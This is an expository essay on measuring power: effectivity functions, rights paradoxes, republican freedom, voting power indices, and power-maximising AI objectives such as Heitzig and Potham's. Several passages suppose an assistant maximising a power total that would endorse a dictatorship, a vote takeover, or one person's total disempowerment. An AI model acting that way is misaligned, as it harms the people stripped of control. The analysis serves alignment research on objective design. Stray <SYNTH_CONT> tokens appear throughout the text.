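Callers on a busy telephone network interfere with one another because what each can do depends on what the others are doing. One way to avoid this problem is to count only guaranteed power, which is what a person can bring about no matter what everyone else does.

Game theorists describe guaranteed power with an *effectivity function*, a list of the sets of outcomes that each person and each group can force. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) defines a group as effective for a set of outcomes if its members have a plan that keeps the result inside that set whatever the others do. If Ann has her own lamp, she is effective for light and for darkness. If the lamp needs both her switch and Ben's to be on, she is effective for darkness, because she can leave her switch off, but not for light.

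Guaranteed power is called alpha-effectivity. Beta-effectivity is weaker, because it only requires that, whatever the others do, the person has a reply that gives the desired result. With the lamp that is lit only when the switches differ, Ann is beta-effective for both light and darkness, since she can get either once she knows where Ben's switch is. But she is alpha-effective for neither, because no position of her switch works wherever Ben puts his. Beta powers can clash, because Ben has the same ones as Ann and they can't both move second. If the rules let Ben move second, he can guarantee either result and Ann can guarantee neither.

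Alpha powers never conflict. Suppose Ann has a plan that guarantees a result in the set X, and Ben has a plan that guarantees a result in the set Y. If both carry out their plans, the result is in both sets, because each plan works whatever the other person does. So X and Y share at least one outcome, and Ann and Ben can together guarantee a result in the overlap. Peleg calls this property superadditivity.

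It follows that adding up guaranteed powers never double counts. We can measure a person's guaranteed power by the largest number of non-overlapping sets of outcomes that the person can guarantee, expressed in bits. If Ann can guarantee any one of k such sets and Ben any one of m, the two of them can guarantee any of the k × m overlaps. Each overlap contains at least one outcome, and no outcome is in two of them, so

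log₂ k + log₂ m ≤ guaranteed power of the pair

For the options in Cohen's locked room, the inequality was reversed and the sum was too high. Guaranteed power also differs between that room and the one that all ten people can leave, even if nobody tries to leave either room. Each person has 0 bits in Cohen's room, because nobody there can be sure of getting out, and 1 bit in the other room.

### Rights that contradict one another

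Economists encountered conflicting powers when they tried to add individual rights to social choice theory, which studies how a society's decisions could follow from its members' preferences. In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a very weak condition of liberalism, under which at least two people each have the sole right to decide between some pair of outcomes. If Ann has this right over x and y and prefers x, society must not choose y when x is available. Sen proved that no rule can respect such rights for all possible preferences and also satisfy the Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an outcome when everyone prefers another available one.

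His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than leave it to a lewd neighbour. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. There are three possible outcomes:

- The prude reads it. His right over his own reading rules this out, because he would rather nobody did.
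- Nobody reads it. The neighbour's right over his own reading rules this out.
- The neighbour reads it. The Pareto principle rules this out, because both men would rather the prude did.

In 1974 Allan Gibbard showed that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Ann and Ben each have a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to decide between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own shirt. Ann wants the colours to differ and Ben wants them to match.

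| Ann's shirt | Ben's shirt | Whose right rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | Ann's, because she would rather wear blue |
| White | Blue | Ben's, because he would rather wear white |
| Blue | White | Ben's, because he would rather wear blue |
| Blue | Blue | Ann's, because she would rather wear white |

Together the rights rule out every outcome, although each concerns only a person's own clothes. These rights resemble beta powers because Ann and Ben may each choose a colour given the other's, so each has a claim to choose last.

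### Rights as available moves

Robert Nozick suggested a different view of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People exercise their rights as they like, which settles some features of the world, and society may then choose among the remaining possibilities. Rights, on this view, don't tell society how to rank outcomes. Peter Gärdenfors formalized this idea in 1981. Peleg and Peters (2010) explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* that a right, in his version, entitles a person or group to have the final outcome fall within a certain set. Ann may ensure that she wears white, or that she wears blue, but she has no right to a mismatch with Ben. They each get dressed, and one of the four outcomes occurs.

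Peleg also proves a converse, which starts from any list of the sets of outcomes that each person and group is supposed to be able to guarantee. Under mild background conditions, rules that give them exactly those powers exist if and only if the powers are superadditive and any person or group that can guarantee a set can also guarantee every larger set containing it. Theorists call such rules a game form because the rules specify the available moves and their results but not what the players want.

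The order of moves is part of the rules. If Ben gets dressed after seeing Ann, he can guarantee that their shirts match, which is more than the right to choose his own shirt. Simultaneous choice gives each person exactly that right.

Ann and Ben still want incompatible things. Peleg shows that under any rules that give them exactly these rights, no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If the shirts match, Ann would rather they differ, and she must have a move that makes them differ, since otherwise Ben could guarantee a match, which his rights don't let him do. If they differ, the same reasoning applies to Ben. Peleg doesn't regard this as a paradox, because players can randomize, as they do in matching pennies, or society can change its rules.

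Sen replied that the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle also survives. If the prude and his neighbour each have a copy of the novel and decide for themselves whether to read it, the neighbour will read his and the prude won't, though both would prefer the reverse. Nozick's approach avoids the contradiction by letting rights prevail over what everyone prefers. Peleg shows more generally that if two people can each rule out the same outcome, then for some preferences there is an equilibrium that everyone would like to leave. One example is the earlier case of two people who both want light but leave their switches off.

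Sen also objected that liberty depends on what happens to people as well as on the moves they can make. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient the treatment the patient would have chosen respects the patient's liberty, even though the patient does nothing. An effectivity function can't represent this, and it may also leave out other features of rights. *Rights as alternative game forms* (Deb 2004) distinguishes protocol and autonomy from power, and finds that the effectivity function captures everything relevant to rights only under a certain condition.

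Nozick's approach seems the better starting point for adding up power because it can't assign people contradictory powers. Sen's objection still limits what we can conclude from the total, since people with plenty of guaranteed power may use it in ways that leave them all worse off.

### What only groups can guarantee

A bigger problem for the total is that people can often control together what none of them can guarantee alone. With the lamp that needs both switches, each person can guarantee only darkness. That is one set of outcomes, or 0 bits, although the two people together have 1 bit. In a majority vote among three people, any two can guarantee either result, but a single voter can't guarantee anything because the other two might vote the other way.

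| Situation | Each person's guaranteed power, in bits | Sum, in bits | Guaranteed power of everyone together, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with a lamp each | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two people, one lamp that needs both switches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people, one lamp lit if the switches differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three people voting by majority | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cohen's room, where one of ten can leave | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
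| A room that all ten people can leave | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A low sum doesn't always mean the rules are bad. In another of Gibbard's examples, which Peleg analyses, Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. She can guarantee that she stays single, and each man can guarantee that she doesn't marry him, but nobody can guarantee a marriage alone. Each of the three therefore has 0 bits, while together they have log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Letting Edwin alone decide whether Angelina marries him would raise the sum, but hardly anyone would want that.

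The same goes for government. If one of the three voters becomes a dictator, that person gains 1 bit and the others still have 0, so the sum rises from 0 to 1. An inequality-averse total rises as well, because by this measure one person gains and nobody loses. An assistant that maximised either total would replace majority voting with a dictatorship. Losing a vote does lower a voter's score on measures that count being decisive some of the time, such as the probabilistic indices in voting theory.

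One could also measure the power of groups directly. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom called individualism, which requires their recommended total to depend only on individual powers. They mention the alternative of basing the total on the collective power of every group, defined by how well the group could attain collective goals, but they don't develop it. One practical difficulty is that n people form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, counting each individual as a group of one. That is 7 groups for three people, 1,023 for ten and over a billion for thirty.

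Including every group doesn't necessarily favour democracy either. With guaranteed power, a majority vote among three people gives 1 bit to each of the three pairs and to the whole group, and nothing to individuals. A dictatorship gives 1 bit to the dictator, to the two pairs that include the dictator, and to the whole group. In both cases four groups have 1 bit and three have none, so any total that treats all groups alike gives the two systems the same score. A plain weighted sum favours the majority vote only if a pair's power counts for more than a single person's. If the total is supposed to explain why democracy is better, the designer needs a reason for that weighting besides wanting democracy to rank above dictatorship.

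### Republican freedom and hostile coalitions

The republicans who disagree with Kramer about the powerful recluse ask for something close to guaranteed power, because they regard being at someone's mercy as a loss of freedom in itself. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) traces this idea to ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, who depended on a master's will however kind the master was. According to *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019), a person is free to make a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere with it.

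But a large enough group could nearly always interfere, so it may seem that no one is ever free. In 2007, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson criticised republican freedom as impossible, and Dowding named the difficulty in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (2011). Simpson's argument in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) relies on the example of a slave with three masters, where any two are strong enough to interfere with him but no one master is. Each master is like a voter in the three-person majority vote.

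In Simpson's first case, one master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind. The slave is at the mercy of each kind master, because either could change sides. In the second case all three are kind, so two would have to turn against him to put him in danger. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he has the same reason to keep his masters happy and only their goodwill protects him. Simpson's real-life parallel is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who takes water from a village well. The man is strong and armed enough to fight off one attacker. If his neighbours have all come to reject caste, he is safe, but only because of that change.

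Republicans could reply that domination always involves one person or one organised body. Niko Kolodny has suggested, without endorsing it, a test that would support them: whether a single agent would succeed in interfering if everyone else's will were held fixed. No master in the second case would. Simpson answers that republicans can't accept this test, because they rely on citizens to restrain the state, and no citizen can overthrow a government alone. Three officials who must turn their keys at the same moment can together launch a missile that none of them can launch alone. If unorganised citizens have the power to resist the state, the kind masters have the power to interfere with the slave. If the citizens don't have that power, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. This agrees with the older republican tradition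 but not with Pettit's version, in which freedom must not depend on anyone's goodwill.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people doesn't have an ability just because it could acquire one. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours would succeed if they attacked her together, but wanting to isn't enough to give them that ability. They must also know of each other's wish, know that the other knows, and have an obvious plan, such as where to meet. Two random neighbours don't meet these conditions, and in a healthy society it is risky to ask around. When white customers in a segregated café all know that they would back one another in throwing out a Black customer, they dominate that customer even if they do nothing. Citizens can likewise restrain a government if they know that others will support a protest, but this doesn't give them the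 power to gang up on any individual they like.

This reply also casts doubt on how effectivity functions treat groups. These functions count everything a group's members could do under a shared plan as part of the group's power, even if the members have no way to agree on one. A realistic measure of group power would have to account for communication, as the earlier comparison of coordinated and independent agents did.

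The reply has drawbacks, though. Lovett and Pettit accept that three masters who have never discussed the matter might find it very easy to join forces, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. Yet they hold that he isn't dominated until the masters can act together. It seems odd that he becomes unfree only when his masters work out how to cooperate, if he had reason to flatter them all along. Unpopular minorities may also still count as dominated on this account, since their neighbours may need no discussion to know what they would do together.

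Pettit puts more weight on the claim that freedom requires adequate rather than absolute security. Security is adequate if people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms can provide some of it where the law doesn't. He limits this requirement to basic liberties, which must be compossible, as Steiner requires of all rights. The requirement resembles the no-clash property, except that laws and customs help make the options secure. Kolodny thinks the trouble with having a master is the slave's inferior rank, and that republicans are really asking for insulation from interference. Pettit rejects that description. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), judges that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

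Another option is to measure unfreedom by the probability of interference. *Being Free, Feeling Free* links this view to Goodin and Jackson, Carter, and Kramer. On this view, people under the rule of law can mostly disregard the small chance of a violent attack. A robustness measure like Cote's could instead count how many people would have to change their minds. The two approaches rank Simpson's cases differently. The last column below assumes that each kind master has a 1% chance of turning hostile, independently of the others.

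| The slave's situation | Changes of mind needed | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|
| One kind master who can act alone | 1 | 1% |
| One hostile master and two kind ones, any two of whom can act | 1 | 2% |
| Three kind masters, any two of whom can act | 2 | 0.03% |

In all three cases the slave has no guaranteed power, because a power is guaranteed only if he would keep it even if everyone else acted together against him. He is safest with three kind masters on both of the other measures, but only the probability distinguishes the first two cases. Republicans object to relying on probability alone, because a single master who was certain to stay kind would then count as no threat to the slave's freedom.

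## What do voting power indices show about shared control?

Theorists have studied voting in more detail than any other form of shared control. Since no single voter in a majority vote has any guaranteed power, theorists ask how often each voter would change the outcome.

The number of votes a person has can be a poor guide to their power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes the rule that the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union used from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes. Together they could cast 10 or 12 votes in favour but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive.

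### Two scores for the same vote

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed a measure of voting power in 1946 while thinking about how a world assembly should vote. Few people noticed, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it from 1965 onwards. A voter has a *swing* when the other votes leave the outcome up to that voter. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, written ψ (psi), is the probability that a voter has a swing if each of the others chooses yes or no by tossing a fair coin.

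Suppose Ann has two votes, Ben and Carol have one each, and a proposal needs three. Ben and Carol can vote in four ways. Ann has a swing in the three where at least one of them votes yes, because the proposal then passes with her support and fails without it, so her power is 3/4. Ben has a swing only if Ann votes yes and Carol votes no, so his power is 1/4, and Carol's is the same. The three powers add up to 5/4.

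The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. In their index, voters come out in support of the proposal one at a time, and the voter whose support is just enough to pass it is pivotal. A person's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which that person is pivotal. Ann is pivotal when she comes second or third, and whoever comes second is pivotal when she comes first. Ann therefore scores 2/3, and Ben and Carol score 1/6 each.

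These scores add up to 1 under any voting rule, because every order has exactly one pivotal voter. Like Steiner's ratio of freedom, the index measures shares, so its total can't show whether one rule gives people more power than another. Felsenthal and Machover point out that three equal voters get 1/3 each whether a proposal needs a majority or unanimity, whereas each voter's ψ is 1/2 under majority rule and 1/4 under unanimity.

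The fixed total is an assumption. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) lists four axioms that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies, and one of them requires the scores to add up to 1. Many theorists have found axioms that single out one measure. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) consider this way of defending an index a failure so far because nobody has given good independent reasons for a whole set of axioms.

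### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover think the two scores measure different things. *Influence* is a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. *Prize power* is the share a voter can expect of a fixed reward that the winners divide. Penrose was measuring influence, while Shapley and Shubik drew on a branch of game theory in which players bargain, make binding deals and split the proceeds.

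Some votes do have a prize, as when a party convention chooses a presidential candidate and the delegations that backed the winner may expect jobs and favours. But the sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes decide whether a group will do something, and the consequences can't be divided among the winners at will. A new law also applies to the people who voted against it. Bargaining over a prize also requires voters to keep their promises, which nobody can check if the ballot is secret.

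Many writers have treated influence as something that can be added up like shares of a prize. They divide each voter's ψ by the total, which gives a share known as the Banzhaf index. This is harmless when comparing voters under one rule, but it can mislead when the rule changes. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) gives an example where three people must all agree to pass a proposal and a fourth has no vote. Each of the three has a ψ of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the fourth person gets a vote and any three of the four can then pass a proposal, each has a ψ of 3/8 and a share of 1/4, so the original three have gained influence although their shares have fallen.

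### When voters merge

Influence does add up exactly in one case. If two voters merge into a bloc that always votes as one, the bloc's ψ equals the sum of theirs. To see why, hold everyone else's votes fixed. If the bloc has no swing, neither member had one before. If it does have a swing, there are three possibilities:

- The proposal needs both members. Each then had a swing only when the other voted yes, which happens half the time.
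- Either member is enough. Each then had a swing only when the other voted no, which also happens half the time.
- One member's vote decides and the other's makes no difference. The first always had a swing and the second never did.

In every case, the members' chances of a swing add up to 1, the same as the bloc's chance. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) uses an axiom about merging players to help single out a version of the measure that applies to games in general.

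Merging can still lower the total across all voters. In a majority vote among three people, each has a ψ of 1/2. If Ann and Ben merge, their bloc has a ψ of 1 and Carol's falls to 0. The total drops from 3/2 to 1, though the committee still decides one yes-or-no question. Ann and Ben also have to settle how to cast their joint vote. If they vote yes only when both want to, each has a swing within the bloc half the time, so each still has a ψ of 1/2. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover 2000) proves that a bloc of two can never give both members more influence than they had before.

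When a bloc has more than two members, its power can differ from the sum of theirs. Under the 1958 rule, France and Germany each had a ψ of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, for a total of 13/16. If the three had voted as a bloc, its ψ would have been only 12/16. Suppose France and Germany merge first. Their bloc has 10/16, the sum of their separate powers, but their merger reduces Belgium's power from 3/16 to 2/16, so Belgium adds only 2/16 when it joins.

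The total can also rise when someone loses their vote. In another of Felsenthal and Machover's examples, one voter has six votes, another has five, and five people have one each. A proposal needs 11 votes to pass. Suppose the largest voter takes over one of the single votes.

| Voter | ψ before | ψ after |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voter | 33/64 | 34/64 |
| Voter with five votes | 31/64 | 30/64 |
| Each person who still has one vote | 1/64 | 2/64 |
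| Person whose vote was taken | 1/64 | 0 |
| Sum | 69/64 | 72/64 |

The four people who keep a single vote gain power because each now needs only three others like them to side with the largest voter, instead of four. An assistant that maximised the plain sum of people's powers would therefore approve of the takeover. An assistant that maximised the sum of their square roots would approve too, since that total rises from about 2.04 to 2.12. To protect the person who loses their vote, the total would have to penalise inequality more heavily than the square roots do.

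Larger blocs can benefit all their members at other people's expense. Suppose six people have one vote each and a proposal needs four. Three of them agree to hold a private majority vote first and then all vote according to the result. Each member's ψ is the chance of a swing in the private vote (1/2) times the bloc's ψ in the main vote (7/8). The other three may respond by forming a bloc too.

| Arrangement | ψ of each of the first three | ψ of each of the other three | Sum |
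|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 5/16 | 5/16 | 1.88 |
| Only the first three form a bloc | 7/16 | 2/16 | 1.69 |
| Both groups form blocs | 4/16 | 4/16 | 1.5 |

Each group gains by forming a bloc, whatever the other group does, but if both form blocs, everyone has less influence than at the start. Gelman (2003) describes this pattern in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this example, the plain sum of everyone's influence falls at each step, so it correctly indicates the loss.

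Felsenthal and Machover's interest in blocs came from a dispute about the European Union. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, two critics of voting power indices, asked why Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece would vote as a bloc if doing so cut their combined share of voting power from about 32% to 25%. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the critics had treated influence as a prize. If the four countries chose the bloc's position by a private vote in which three had to agree, each would have a ψ of 0.133. Alone, Italy, the most powerful of them, had 0.113, and Greece and Portugal had 0.059 each.

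### The chance of getting one's way

Penrose also connected a voter's power with the chance r that the outcome goes the way the person votes. With probability ψ the voter has a swing and is sure to get their way. Otherwise the others have already settled the outcome, and the voter's own coin toss agrees with it half the time. So

r = ψ + ½ (1 − ψ) = ½ + ½ψ

Felsenthal and Machover call this Penrose's identity. Under the 1958 rule, for example, France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or 21/32, which is half of 1 plus its voting power of 5/16. Luxembourg was on the winning side half the time despite having no power.

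Adding up the identity over n voters shows what a plain sum of their powers measures:

Σ r = ½n + ½ Σ ψ

The left-hand side is the expected number of people who get their way. In the committee where Ann has two votes, this is 7/8 + 5/8 + 5/8, or 2.125 people out of three. If an outsider decided by tossing a coin, it would be 1.5. The difference, 0.625, is half the sum of ψ, which is 5/4. The sum of ψ therefore measures how much better the rule does than chance at matching the outcome to people's votes. It can exceed 1 because several people can get their way at once, so it isn't an amount of control that the voters divide between them.

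Penrose's identity also links voting power to goal-attainment power. A voter has two possible goals, that the proposal passes and that it fails. Someone who wants it to pass votes yes and succeeds with probability P(pass | yes), while someone who wants it to fail votes no and succeeds with probability 1 − P(pass | no). The sum of these two capabilities is

1 + P(pass | yes) − P(pass | no) = 1 + ψ

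because a yes vote makes the proposal more likely to pass only when the voter has a swing. With ζ = 1 and no delay, goal-attainment power is therefore log₂ (1 + ψ), or equivalently log₂ 2r. It runs from 0 bits for a voter like Luxembourg to 1 bit for a dictator. Ann has 0.81 bits, and Ben and Carol have 0.32 each, for a total of 1.45 bits over a single yes-or-no question.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out ζ = 1, and the simple link with ψ does not hold for higher values. With ζ = 2, a voter's power depends on how their chances divide between the two goals. Ann can always block the proposal and can pass it three times in four, which gives her log₂ (1 + 9/16), or 0.64 bits. Ben and Carol can each pass it half the time and block it three times in four, which gives them −0.30 bits each. The total is only 0.04 bits, although the voting rule and the assumption about how people vote are the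 same.

### Power and luck

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness as the extra chance that comes from trying. A person's success is the sum of the two. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) illustrates the distinction with Mexico and Costa Rica, which have a powerful neighbour in the United States. If Mexico's interests coincide with US interests more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not more powerful.

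Barry attacked both the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices for assuming that a committee has a fixed amount of power to share out. Felsenthal and Machover agree that the shares add up to a fixed total, but reply that the values of ψ, the measure behind the Banzhaf index, do not. They also find it ironic that Barry called the Banzhaf index "a mere gimmick" but reinvented ψ. When everyone votes by coin toss, his measure of luck equals 1/2 and his measure of decisiveness equals ½ψ.

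This answers Barry only if votes are random, because luck is then the same for everyone and easy to subtract. Suppose that under the 1958 rule France, Germany and Italy had always agreed, and Luxembourg had always agreed with them. Luxembourg would have won every vote without ever having a swing. A total of how often people get their way would count Luxembourg's luck as power.

Barry thought that someone has more power the more opposition they could overcome, whether or not anyone opposes them. So he didn't equate power with being decisive in the situation people actually face, either. Dowding developed this into a definition in which a person's power doesn't change when other people's preferences do. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have.

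Lukes and Haglund doubt that luck and power can be separated cleanly. Dowding argues that capitalists are "systematically lucky", because governments that want to be re-elected tend to look after business without being asked. Lukes and Haglund answer that politicians do so because their chances of re-election depend on how business behaves, which gives capitalists power even if they never lobby anyone. They add that business's favourable position results partly from political choices, since Scandinavian countries have distributed income and welfare quite differently. This objection applies strongly to voting indices, which count only what happens after a proposal has been made, so someone who owns the newspapers or decides what comes to a vote may have great influence but a ψ of zero.

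### When votes aren't coin tosses

The assumption that people vote at random affects totals most in large electorates. If n people vote by tossing coins, the share voting yes is nearly always close to one half, and the chance that one vote decides a majority election is about 0.8/√n. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this model against American and European elections and rejected it. They found that this chance falls roughly as 1/n, because large electorates produce far fewer close results than coin tosses would.

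To see how much this matters, suppose everyone has the same probability of voting yes, but this probability varies between elections, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Gelman and colleagues mention this model as a first improvement on treating votes as coin tosses, though they think it is still too simple.

| Number of voters | Chance of a swing with coin tosses | Sum for all voters | Chance of a swing with varying support | Sum for all voters |
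|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 80 | 0.08% | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 800 | 0.0008% | 8 |

If each voter decides by coin toss, a hundredfold increase in the number of voters makes their total voting power ten times as large, although the electorate still makes only one decision. The total stays the same if the level of support is assumed to vary instead. Whether larger electorates contain more voting power therefore depends on how people are assumed to vote.

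The same assumption affects how many votes each country or state should get in a council. A citizen's power is the chance that their state's votes are decisive in the council, multiplied by the chance that their own vote is decisive within the state. The first chance is roughly proportional to the state's number of votes. If the second falls as 1/√n, citizens of different states have equal power when each state's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, as Penrose recommended. If it falls as 1/n, votes should be proportional to population. Gelman and colleagues conclude that the square-root rule is unfair to people in large states.

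The Shapley–Shubik index fits the 1/n pattern. Abizadeh and Vetta note that it equals the probability of a swing if all voters have the same chance of voting yes and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In the committee where Ann has two votes, this again gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) therefore recommends the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief influences everyone's choice, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure when people vote independently. But Felsenthal and Machover object that voters who all behave like clones are no longer the unknown voters such measures are supposed to describe.

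Their main defence of coin tosses is that ψ measures the power that a rule gives people, leaving aside their opinions, alliances and diplomatic skill, and was never meant to predict elections. On this view, equal voting power is like equality before the law, which doesn't ensure that everyone fares equally well. They add that the designers of a constitution can't know what future voters will want, so it is most reasonable to treat all combinations of votes as equally likely.

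This is a good reason to use ψ to compare the rules of a small committee, but a weaker reason to adopt the square-root rule. Designers can know that close results are generally scarce in large electorates without knowing what anyone will want. Gelman and colleagues also point out that someone who knows nothing about particular voters can use models other than random voting.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives some evidence on the other side. In its experiment, people bargained in online chat rooms with blocks of votes of different sizes. Two standard indices matched the power the blocks turned out to have, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But the participants were trading favours in small groups, so the result doesn't settle how often one vote decides a national election.

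### Power exercised with others

Abizadeh and Vetta object to the idea of a swing itself. When three people pass a proposal unanimously under majority rule, nobody has a swing, because it would pass with any two of them. It seems wrong to conclude that none of them helped pass it. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that people can exercise power by contributing to a result, even if it would have happened without them.

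Their *recursive measure* gives partial credit for such contributions. For each way the votes could fall, a voter scores 1 if they are on the winning side and have a swing, and 0 if they are on the losing side. A voter on the winning side without a swing gets the average of their scores in all the cases where one member of that side switches and the outcome stays the same. Working out those scores may require further switches. In the unanimous vote, any one of the three could switch. Each voter would have a swing in two of the three resulting cases and be on the losing side in the third, so each scores 2/3. A voter's power is their average score over all the ways the votes could fall.

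The result is an expected degree of contribution, whereas ψ is a probability of making the difference. The next table compares the three measures for the committee where Ann has two votes and for a majority vote among 101 people.

| Measure | Ann | Ben and Carol, each | Sum | Each of 101 equal voters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 8 |
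| Recursive | 0.83 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 51 |

The recursive total for a majority vote is always the size of the smallest majority, which is 51 for 101 people. Suppose 60 of them vote yes. If supporters switch at random until only 51 are left, each of the original 60 has a 51/60 chance of being among them and so of having a swing. Their scores therefore add up to 51, and the total is the same however many people are on the winning side.

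This makes the measure a poor basis for a power total. It gives each of 101 voters about half the power of a dictator, and counts a single decision 51 times. It also gives people credit for much of what Penrose would call luck. Each of the 101 voters is on the winning side about 54% of the time, and 50 of those 54 percentage points count as power. Abizadeh and Vetta would reply that people who win together aren't merely lucky, because their votes helped cause the result. That is plausible if the question is who deserves credit or blame for a decision, but less convincing if it is how much people can change, since a voter without a swing can't change the outcome by acting alone.

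Abizadeh and Vetta require a bloc to have at least as much power as its strongest member. They don't claim that members' scores should be added up, and they see no good reason to expect a bloc's power to equal the sum of its members' power. In a three-person majority vote, for example, their measure gives each voter a power of 2/3, so any two voters have 4/3 between them, but if those two merge, the bloc has a power of 1.

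## How do AI objectives built on human power treat people who affect each other?

A voting power index only describes a rule, but an AI system built to maximise a total of people's power would act to raise that total. Any mistake in how the total handles shared control would therefore affect what the system does to people. Heitzig and Potham have worked out such an objective in detail, and Yang and colleagues have tested simpler ones in a simulated world where two people share a space with an assistant.

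### The inequality-averse total

Heitzig and Potham start with each person's goal-attainment power, I, and combine everyone's figures at a given moment into one number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much extra weight the total gives to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, each person contributes 2^(−I), which we can call a shortfall. The shortfall is 1 for someone with no bits of power, ½ for someone with one bit and ¼ for someone with two. P rises as the shortfalls shrink. If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, their shortfalls add up to 1 and P is 0. If Ann has 2 bits and Ben has none, their shortfalls add up to 1.25 and P is −0.32, although their power adds up to 2 bits in both cases.

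The formula follows from a list of axioms, of which these matter most here:

- *Individualism.* P depends only on the individual powers.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who has which amount of power, so a system that maximised P would have no favourite user.
- *Disempowerment focus.* Adding a person with unlimited power leaves P the same.
- *Delay invariance.* If everyone's chances of success shrink by the same factor, the ranking of situations stays the same.
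- *Inequality aversion.* Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises P, as long as the recipient doesn't end up with more than the giver.
- *Limited trade-off.* Some losses are so large that no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for them.

Individualism, anonymity and some technical conditions together mean that the total must come from transforming each person's power in the same way and adding up the results. Delay invariance then leaves three kinds of transformation. The first gives the plain sum, the second gives more weight to a bit the more powerful its recipient already is, and the third is −2^(−ξI). Inequality aversion rules out the first, because moving a bit from one person to another doesn't change the plain sum, and the second, because it rewards concentration. Limited trade-off also rules out both, because under either one a large enough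 gain for one person could make up for any loss.

The disempowerment focus alone would have excluded them, since in either case one person with unlimited power would outweigh everyone else. Keeping the plain sum therefore means rejecting this axiom too. That isn't unreasonable, because the axiom has an odd consequence. Each additional person adds a shortfall, so P falls whenever the population grows, however powerful the newcomer is. If three people each have a lamp, their plain sum is 3 bits, but P is −0.58. For one of them alone, P would be 1. Heitzig and Potham expect large-scale uses to raise problems of population ethics like those in welfare theory.

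P describes a single moment. The system's objective combines the values of P over the whole future, giving more weight to the near future and penalising uncertainty and large swings over time. The system maximises this long-term total "softly", meaning it usually but not always picks the best action. In the 2025 version's experiment, an action that was better by one bit was 32 times as likely to be picked. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because the system's model may be wrong and their measure probably misses some aspects of power.

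Computing P separately for each moment matters when people take turns. Suppose Ann has 2 bits and Ben has 1 for an hour, and then they swap. P is about 0.42 in both hours, just as it would be if Ann always had the extra bit. Ben's individual power includes some of the value of his coming turn, but the total does not depend on whether the remaining inequality alternates or always favours the same person. Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of computing each person's lifetime power first and then combining people, which can reward turn-taking if ξ is large enough. They combine people first mostly for practical reasons, such as having a figure for people's present power and being able to use standard training methods.

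### The last bit

With ξ = 1, no gain to Ben can make up for taking away Ann's last bit if he also starts with one. Their shortfalls start at ½ each and add up to 1. If Ann drops to 0 bits, her shortfall alone is 1, and Ben's is always above zero, so the sum exceeds 1. Raising Ben to 10 bits, or about a thousand options, brings P to −0.001, but no further gain to Ben can bring it back to 0. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to the idea in welfare economics that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

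The protection weakens when more people stand to gain. Suppose Carol also has 1 bit, so the three shortfalls add up to 1.5. If Ann loses her bit, leaving her with no choice at all, while Ben and Carol rise to 3 bits (eight options) each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement.

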